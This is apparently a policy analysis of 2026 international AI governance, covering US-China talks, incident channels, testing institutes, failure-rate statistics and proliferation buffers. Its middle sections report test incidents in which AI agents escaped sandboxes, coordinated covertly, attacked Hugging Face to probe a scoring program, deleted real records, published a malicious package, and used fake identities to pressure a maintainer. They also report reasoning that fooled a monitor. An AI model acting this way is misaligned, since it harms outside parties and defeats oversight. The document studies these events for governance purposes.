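The United States and China have started a separate bilateral track. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

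According to Asia Times (2026), commentators in China attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships in July with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. The measured American lead gives this explanation little support, but the commentators' view shows that each side can read the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness.

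China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first exchange took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed in wording. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI" dialogue and said it would meet "in November 2026".

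The difference in names is odd, because *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. This difference is probably harmless, but a similar mismatch over "incident" could do harm, and the White House fact sheet did not say what would count as one. If an American model on a test broke into a server in Shanghai, copied nothing and left, Chinese officials might call that an attack, while American officials might call it a software fault that the developer had already repaired. The channel is meant for this kind of event, but the two sides could disagree about whether it required a call.

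In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?"), Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what Chinese participants wanted to settle next. The article lists a common grading of risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and rules for incident reports. The rules would cover which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that does not report. The article also calls for other countries to have a voice. The grading would be a small shared assessment, because two governments that agree on which behaviour is a serious loss of control have partly agreed on how to describe the technology, even if neither discloses anything about a particular model.

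On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the new round of dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("US Treasury Secretary: the US and China launch a new round of AI dialogue") reports that Bessent wanted it to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. The direct channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

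Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still gave November as the date of the next exchange.

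Abiri argues that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. They could start by describing their existing checks to each other. The American side could explain how its voluntary cyber tests work without revealing the test questions, and the Chinese side could explain what its security assessment covers and whether anyone examines models that companies use only internally. Each would then know how much weight to give the other's claim that a system has been tested.

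How well such talks work depends largely on who attends. When the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. If the talks are placed inside trade negotiations, trade officials will have the standing to make a deal, but they may be tempted to exchange a safety measure for a tariff cut, and few of them can judge a test result. Adding a scientist from each country's main testing institute to its delegation would be a simple remedy.

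### What information reaches each body

The four kinds of information reach these bodies very unevenly. The table sets out what each one works from.

| Body | Capabilities | Compute | Developers | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Published test results | Published estimates | Public documents, such as safety frameworks | Published trends |
| UN scientific panel | Published research | Published research | Published research | Published research |
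| NAAIMES | Its own joint tests, mainly of open-weight models | Not part of its joint work | Little beyond the set-up of the models it tests | Little, since its joint tests do not track one scale over time |
| World Internet Conference | Published evaluations | No threshold or count of its own | Public records of incidents | Public benchmarks |
| US-China channel | Not part of the agreed channel | Not part of the agreed channel | Warnings of serious incidents, once the channel works | Not part of the agreed channel |

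None of the five bodies receives confidential figures on compute or regular reports on what developers run internally. The lack of compute figures is tolerable because outsiders can estimate compute, but outsiders have no comparable way to observe internal deployment. The five bodies would probably learn late that a company had begun to use a much stronger model to build its successor.

Individual members of NAAIMES, such as the British institute and the European Commission, have more information than the network does, but they cannot share all of it because companies supplied much of it in confidence. The quickest improvement would be for these members to give Bengio's team or the UN panel short statements of their conclusions without naming any models. For example, they could report whether any model they had tested could complete the 32-step network attack.

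### Plans for something stronger

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A 21st country had joined by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

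Five of the ten founding members of NAAIMES were among the signatories: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and Britain, the members with the most experience of testing frontier models, did not sign.

Calling a meeting when a model crosses a threshold is attractive because it commits nobody to a policy. But someone has to establish that the model has crossed it. Suppose the rule is that states meet once a model completes the 32-step attack at least once in ten attempts, and a new model succeeds 10% of the time. An institute that makes ten attempts has a

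1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of seeing a success. If two institutes each run the test separately, they will reach opposite verdicts about 45% of the time, although they are testing the same model in the same way. A rule that required 30 successes in 100 attempts would almost never misjudge that model, and would almost always catch one that succeeded half the time. It would also cost ten times as much to apply. Negotiators who write "capability threshold" into a treaty will therefore have to settle the number of attempts, the computing time and the safeguards too, or the first meeting will be about whether there should have been a meeting.

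In November, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain took a more practical approach, together with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The declaration also gives NAAIMES a role in making results comparable. This may be the year's most useful promise for a shared assessment, since comparable results are what Bengio's team and the UN panel lack most. However, the promise has no deadline, and limiting publication to non-sensitive findings could exclude most of what matters about cyber and biological capabilities.

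The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification in its list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The difference may be a clerical error, but verification is the item states are least likely to agree on.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the tightest timetable on 23 November, when he called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The UN's record suggests a year is optimistic. In September 2024 its members agreed to set up a scientific panel, which has no power over anyone, and they then took 11 months to settle the terms and another six to appoint the experts.

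Britain prefers the G20, the group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20's great advantage is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country can block a text.

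The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump vowed at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology. The United States has a clear interest in this position, because American companies build most of the models that a global body would inspect, and the country would be harmed most by that body's mistakes and leaks. China publicly takes the opposite position. Xi called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, though China did not sign the September call either.

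American officials have objected much more to rules and control than to measurement. Their institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain in July, and much of what NAAIMES has agreed builds on the institute's work on statistics and benchmarks. American officials might therefore accept a proposal to publish test results in a common format, but they would not accept one for an institution that sets binding standards. Supporters of the September call could make these separate proposals and start with the common format.

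They could also convene states without American consent, as long as one government with access to the models published what it found. This would have worked in April 2026, when Britain released its Mythos results within a week or so of Anthropic's announcement. 20 governments could have met to discuss those results before the end of the month. But in late September, when the White House was asking companies to withhold new models from British testers, the same governments would have had little to discuss except the developers' own reports.

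## What the assessment does for reliability

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that the intruders were its own AI agents, which had been taking a hacking test.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, its investigators would have found stolen login details, commands relayed through other companies' accounts, and an intruder that went from one compromised program to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. Asking the US government would not have helped, because for nine days after the break-in began not even OpenAI knew who was responsible. The incident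 channel that the United States and China have since agreed on can likewise carry a warning only after a developer has noticed something.

An agent that strays from its task can also harm countries outside the rivalry. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and they could have been in any country.

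Some faults in a rival's models hold the rival back, such as an agent giving up early or getting its sums wrong, and an official who sees AI mainly as a contest might welcome them. The agents in the 2026 incidents were skilled and persistent, but they carried on when they should have stopped. No government seems to gain from a rival's agents doing that on the open internet.

### The agents that left their tests

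OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the agents away from the internet and each other. Agents found a way to leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and then to reach the internet through that service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Many had exercises that could not be solved as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their methods, and they attacked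 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

There had been warnings since late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging notes and using the internet without permission. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found similar activity but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the package service crashed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

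Anthropic's incidents came from a simpler mistake. In four cases, a Claude model was told that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

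UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

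| Operator | When the agents acted | When the operator understood | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | 10–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic (earliest case) | January | August | September |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

In the two company cases, most of the delay came before the company understood what had happened. A legal reporting deadline has no effect on incidents the developer has not found.

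### What another government would have needed, and when

Before the tests began, another government would have needed to know that a developer would be running hacking agents with safeguards off, what those agents could connect to, and whom to call. Knowing these things does not require a test score or a model's weights.

Once someone noticed the intrusion, a few technical details would have been enough to identify the source. OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems, and that its investigation had found the same outside account and an OpenAI server name. Two rival governments could compare such traces within hours without showing each other any transcripts.

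Explaining an incident takes longer than reporting it, and the first explanation may be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. A government that had ended its inquiry in July would have blamed the network settings and missed a fault in the models. An early report should therefore cover only what happened, and the parties should expect a second report on causes.

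Other states would also have to trust whoever investigates. METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They did not assess how OpenAI had responded to the early warnings, which a foreign government would probably have wanted to know most. METR acknowledges that it knew a serious investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. The Decoder reported that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

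### What capability scores leave out

Reliability depends on what a model usually does, including when it is stuck, and capability evaluations do not measure that. In the British tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and five other models did so in none of 44. These rates are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

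Capability scores would not have predicted which models overstep most. Anthropic built simulated software tasks and counted how often each model tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, and Mythos 5, a much more capable model, tried in 59%. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, never tried.

Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation and, separately, asked it about the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually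 answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the task, but even with all 16 it attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

Five of the other six models the researchers tested also often attacked in the simulation after giving the right answer in questioning. An institute that relied on questionnaires would have reported all of them as safe. But the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results, so they had the least usable evidence about one of the newest models.

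States also need to know whether safeguards hold, and where developers switch them off. Anthropic tested its own safeguards on three of its incidents. The cyberattack filters on its released models would have blocked all three. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

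The filters that would have worked were turned off, as they usually are when developers test for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An accurate report on a released model's safeguards may therefore give other governments little information about how the model behaves inside the company.

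### How longer tasks multiply failures

Reliability and capability combine in a way that neither score shows. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping its instructions in each hour of work, measured in the time a skilled person would need. If that chance is constant, the number of tasks in a thousand in which it oversteps at least once is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999^hours).

The harm then depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose one in 100 oversteps reaches an outside system when the agent works in a closed environment, and one in two does when it has internet access and passwords.

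| Length of task | Tasks with an overstep, per 1,000 | Reaching outside systems: closed environment | Reaching outside systems: open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 8 hours | 8.0 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| 27 hours | 26.7 | 0.27 | 13.3 |

The model is equally reliable in every row, yet the expected number of outside incidents rises from one in 100,000 tasks to more than 13 in 1,000. This is also why the British findings matter outside testing, where people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision (AISI, 2026).

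At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate holds and users assign the longest tasks that models can manage, developers must halve the hourly failure rate just as often to keep failures per thousand tasks from growing.

The example is probably too optimistic about long tasks, because agents seem more likely to overstep when they are stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the exercises agents discussed on their message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents pursued riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. Failures can also cluster, because one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others. An average of 13 incidents per thousand tasks could mean that incidents are spread evenly over time, or that a long quiet period is followed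 by 700 agents attacking the same company.

Proving that a failure rate is low takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent oversteps in fewer than one task in 1,000, an institute needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If all 122 British runs had been independent and free of failures, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 2.4%. Few institutes can carry out thousands of day-long runs, so they will also need incident records from ordinary use, where developers see far more tasks.

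### Thresholds for acting and for relaxing

A threshold lets states decide in advance which finding will make them act together. They could agree that once a model can finish the 32-step network attack used in the British tests, every developer with a comparable model must cut its hacking tests off from the internet and monitor them live. Institutes can measure whether a model has reached the threshold, and inspectors can then check that developers have contained their tests. Because the trigger is a capability, nobody has to prove first that a particular model is likely to misbehave.

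Deciding when to relax a limit is harder. Finke considers an agreement that caps the compute for training runs and asks what should allow the parties to raise the cap. An accurate condition is one that is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies that want to train larger models try to satisfy it on paper. A verifiable condition is one on which every party can agree whether it has been met. The two qualities usually pull against each other, because progress in safety research and society's ability to cope with AI have no obvious finishing line. Finke grades several conditions on both:

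| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High |
| A period passes without AI incidents | Medium | High |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High |
| Safety research and wider preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium |

Finke gives an example of how a precise test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a system's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits because of the first result would have relied on safeguards that the public soon defeated.

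A period without incidents is also weak evidence, as Finke accepts. Systems that behave well under a limit may not do so once it is lifted, and someone who wants to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Given the 2026 record, the "high" grade for verifiability also seems generous. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so until then its record would have looked clean because nobody had searched it properly. The condition could also reward a state for not looking for incidents. Before counting incidents, rivals would need to agree on how thoroughly each developer must search its transcripts.

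Finke would give accuracy the most weight, assuming governments fear AI about as much as those of the 1960s feared nuclear war. Governments that are less afraid will probably care more about whether they can check a rival's compliance. Finke proposes leaving the conditions open at first. The limit would last five years while a new organisation drafted them, and if the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Leaving the conditions open makes sense because nobody can yet write accurate ones, but at the current rate METR measures, five years is more than 16 doublings, so the parties would be wise to ask for a first draft much sooner.

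AISI has already tried something similar on a small scale. After its incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. About two months later it had met them and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An outsider could check all three changes, though none of them makes Mythos 5 behave better. Improving its own safeguards seems the right choice for a testing institute, which has to contain models that may misbehave. A rival state would accept the same approach only if someone other than the developer confirmed that the changes had been made.

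### Helping a rival by making its agents reliable

Sharing research on reliability could also speed up a rival's progress. Companies and armies will get much more out of an agent they can trust with a week's work. Anthropic, for example, makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It found that more training on appropriate boundaries reduced biased reasoning. If a Chinese developer copied the method, its agents might be less likely to attack strangers, which American officials should want, but they might also be more useful, which many of those officials don't want.

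The rival might not have fewer incidents. If it halved its agents' failure rate and then gave them tasks twice as long, they would still fail about as often per thousand tasks. The objection is therefore a good reason for care with training methods. Test scenarios need some care too, because a developer could train its models to pass them. But an institute can publish failure rates and keep the scenarios private.

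Incident reports carry much less of this risk. A developer that reads about the Hugging Face attack learns to isolate its tests, watch for agents leaving each other notes, and stop a run when an alert sounds. None of that makes its models more capable. The underlying evidence does contain company secrets. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and withheld some figures as intellectual property, but METR could still publish the scale of the attack, its course and its probable motive.

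Reports have drawbacks for the developer. OpenAI's report revealed that the company had an unreleased model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for persistence and for working with other agents. That would interest rivals as well as anyone trying to assess what developers use internally. The report also describes flaws that the agents found in the package service, but OpenAI had first told the service's maker about them and worked with it on repairs.

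Rivals can act on such reports quickly. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Nine days later Anthropic, one of its main competitors, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), citing the disclosure and urging other developers to search their own records. Neither company had to share its training methods with the other.

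## What the assessment does for limits on proliferation

Making agents more reliable does little to stop deliberate misuse, because an agent that does exactly what its user wants will do so for a criminal too. Governments that worry about misuse need to know who will have a dangerous capability, and when. A shared assessment can rarely stop a capability from spreading, but states can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare.

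### Six routes and the warning each one gives

A capability can leave its first developer in several ways, and no single kind of information gives warning of them all.

| Route | Best source of warning | How early |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the weights of a comparable model | Rate of progress, then the developer's release plans | Months for a rough date, about two weeks for the exact one |
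| Someone steals the weights | Information about developers' security | Months of notice that a theft could succeed, usually none of the theft itself |
| A rival trains its model on another model's outputs | The developer's records of what customers ask | Days or weeks, if the developer checks while it is happening |
| A developer sells access | Capability tests before release, and the developer's checks on customers | Up to about a month |
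| Another developer reaches the same level with cheaper methods | Rate of progress | Months |
| Chips or staff move | Compute figures for chips; almost nothing for staff | A year or more for a large data centre, far less for smuggled chips or a new employee |

The Chinese company Z.ai gave an unusually clear warning in August 2026, when it launched its GLM-5.3 model as an online service but held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing the model.

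These delays are shorter than the time a full government test takes. Z.ai released the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, more than a week after the weights became publicly available. If Z.ai and Moonshot had waited a month, other governments could have read the results before the releases became irreversible.

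A government that watched only for new data centres and very large training runs would have missed both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. On the browser test that CAISI and its British partner used for Kimi K3, Z.ai's score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding software flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. Moonshot AI likewise made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

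Evidence that a rival has trained on a model's outputs usually emerges late and is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve K3, and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. The article suggests that K3's weak cyber results fit the first accusation. That is plausible, since a company that can query a model only with its safeguards on will learn little from it about hacking. But training K3 on less cyber material would produce the same results. Anthropic's records of who sent which questions would be much better evidence, but other governments can't see them.

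Theft is the most dangerous route in one respect, because the thief gets the capability immediately, however far behind other developers are. A government therefore can't rely on a published lag of seven months if an enemy has copied the model file.

### The time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences against it.

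The buffer exists because the most advanced models become more expensive to train over time, while any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to reproduce. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner therefore distinguishes between tracking who is closest to building the next frontier model and keeping a particular ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A state can do the first by watching a few companies with enormous data centres, but the second requires watching more and more people as the cost falls.

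The buffer is much shorter for cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

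Suppose a closed model that can attack small company networks comes out today, and an open-weight model with the same ability follows in seven months, or 213 days. The table uses CAISI's testing time for GLM-5.2, and the other durations are assumptions.

| Step | Days it takes | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| An institute tests the model | 22 | 22 |
| Experts from several states compare evidence and agree on a statement | 30 | 52 |
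| Governments warn software makers, hospitals and power companies | 14 | 66 |
| Software makers find and fix the flaws | 60 | 126 |
| Hospitals and power companies install the fixes | 60 | 186 |
| A comparable open-weight model appears | – | 213 |

The defenders finish with 27 days to spare. Testing, agreement and warnings take 66 days, almost a third of the buffer, before repairs begin. If the lag is five months instead of seven, the open model appears when hospitals are less than halfway through installing the fixes. If it is four months, the model appears shortly before software makers finish writing them.

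States could save the first 22 days if the institute got the model a month before release. They could save another 30 days by warning software makers based on preliminary results and agreeing on the wording later. Waiting for an annual report would be much worse, because the open model would usually be released before the report appeared.

Toner would start preparing before the first model with a given capability appears, as soon as forecasters can clearly predict that capability. An early start matters most for biological threats, where Toner's examples of defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production. A government could perhaps tighten screening rules in seven months, but it could not build a vaccine industry in that time. For biology, a trend that points to danger two years ahead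 is therefore more useful than a test confirming that the danger has arrived.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models that criminals already have much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 illustrates that risk because it was built from the published weights of GLM-5.2, and anyone with enough chips and skill could have started from the same weights.

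### What the limited release of Mythos achieved

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to try to create such a buffer. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations to join.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, concludes that GLM-5.3 shares Mythos Preview's strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. If that is right, the head start lasted about five months. The researchers also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

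Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so evidence from other sources is useful. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays a comparison in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

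Barry's estimate implies a different answer, because a model launched in mid-August that was six to seven months behind would match the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws in source code (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower on the browser test (54.4% to 78.0%). A minister who asked whether "the Mythos capability" had spread could therefore have been told yes or no, depending on whether the adviser looked at finding flaws, building attacks or average performance. States that want to measure a buffer first have to specify which capability they mean.

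Fasano and colleagues report that partners used the five months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so the timeline's 60 days for fixes may be too short.

Limiting access to Mythos was probably still worthwhile, because selling it to everyone would have given attackers the same five months. But inviting more organisations to search for flaws will not help much if maintainers can't fix the ones they already know about. Governments would do better to pay for engineers to write and test repairs. A shared assessment could also track what proportion of reported flaws software makers have fixed, so that governments know whether the buffer is being used.

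### Moonshot's missing training data

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit the harm from publishing the model's weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the older K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

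The score rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. It would have risen by 57.2 without the cuts, so they removed about a sixth of the improvement. A model that learns to write and debug software well also learns much of how to attack it, and Moonshot could not remove that knowledge without making its product worse.

The method is still harder to undo than ordinary safeguards. Anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training, in which a model learns to decline harmful requests. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. To restore what Moonshot left out, a user has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

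However, one developer's restraint does little if others don't follow. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker put off by K3.1 Pro's lower score could download V4.1-Flash instead. If developers agreed to test their models with and without such cuts and publish both scores, governments could at least see what the practice achieves. They could also find out whether larger cuts are possible without much harm to ordinary programming.

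### Controls by Washington and Beijing

Governments can also restrict access directly. After the American restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable and apologised to its customers for the disruption. It restored access to some US organisations once the government approved, according to notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restrictions, which were aimed at foreigners, therefore also interrupted the work of American defenders for a time.

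China has required licences to export some AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms, since 2020. If it extended this requirement to the weights of models with strong cyber capabilities, Moonshot and Z.ai would need permission before publishing them. This could lengthen the buffer for every country, including the United States. It would also make China less attractive as a technology partner, because free downloadable models are one of its main attractions. Chinese officials might instead want licences to keep valuable technology at home, and other governments could not tell which motive mattered unless China published the criteria.

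The American and Chinese governments both have reasons to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and criminal groups, which could attack either country. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on whether the two states could coordinate against such misuse. Among the obvious measures, limits on publishing weights would fall mainly on Chinese companies, while closer checks on paying customers would fall mainly on American ones. A deal in which each country accepted the measure that mainly affects its own companies would probably be easier to negotiate than a single rule for both.

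The two governments could begin with a common list of abilities they don't want such groups to have, without revealing which of their own models have those abilities. Chinese and American licensing offices could then apply the list separately.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield proposes a more ambitious system, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not meet the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to states that had not met the standards of a new International AI Agency. A state that later met them could buy chips again.

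Members would build the system in four phases. They would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. They would then audit suppliers, require security features on the chips themselves, and finally withhold chips from states outside the agreement. Few countries would have to take part at the start, because the supply chain is concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The rules would cover only about one chip in 400,000, so ordinary buyers would hardly notice them. If a state stockpiled chips beforehand, they would soon be out of date.

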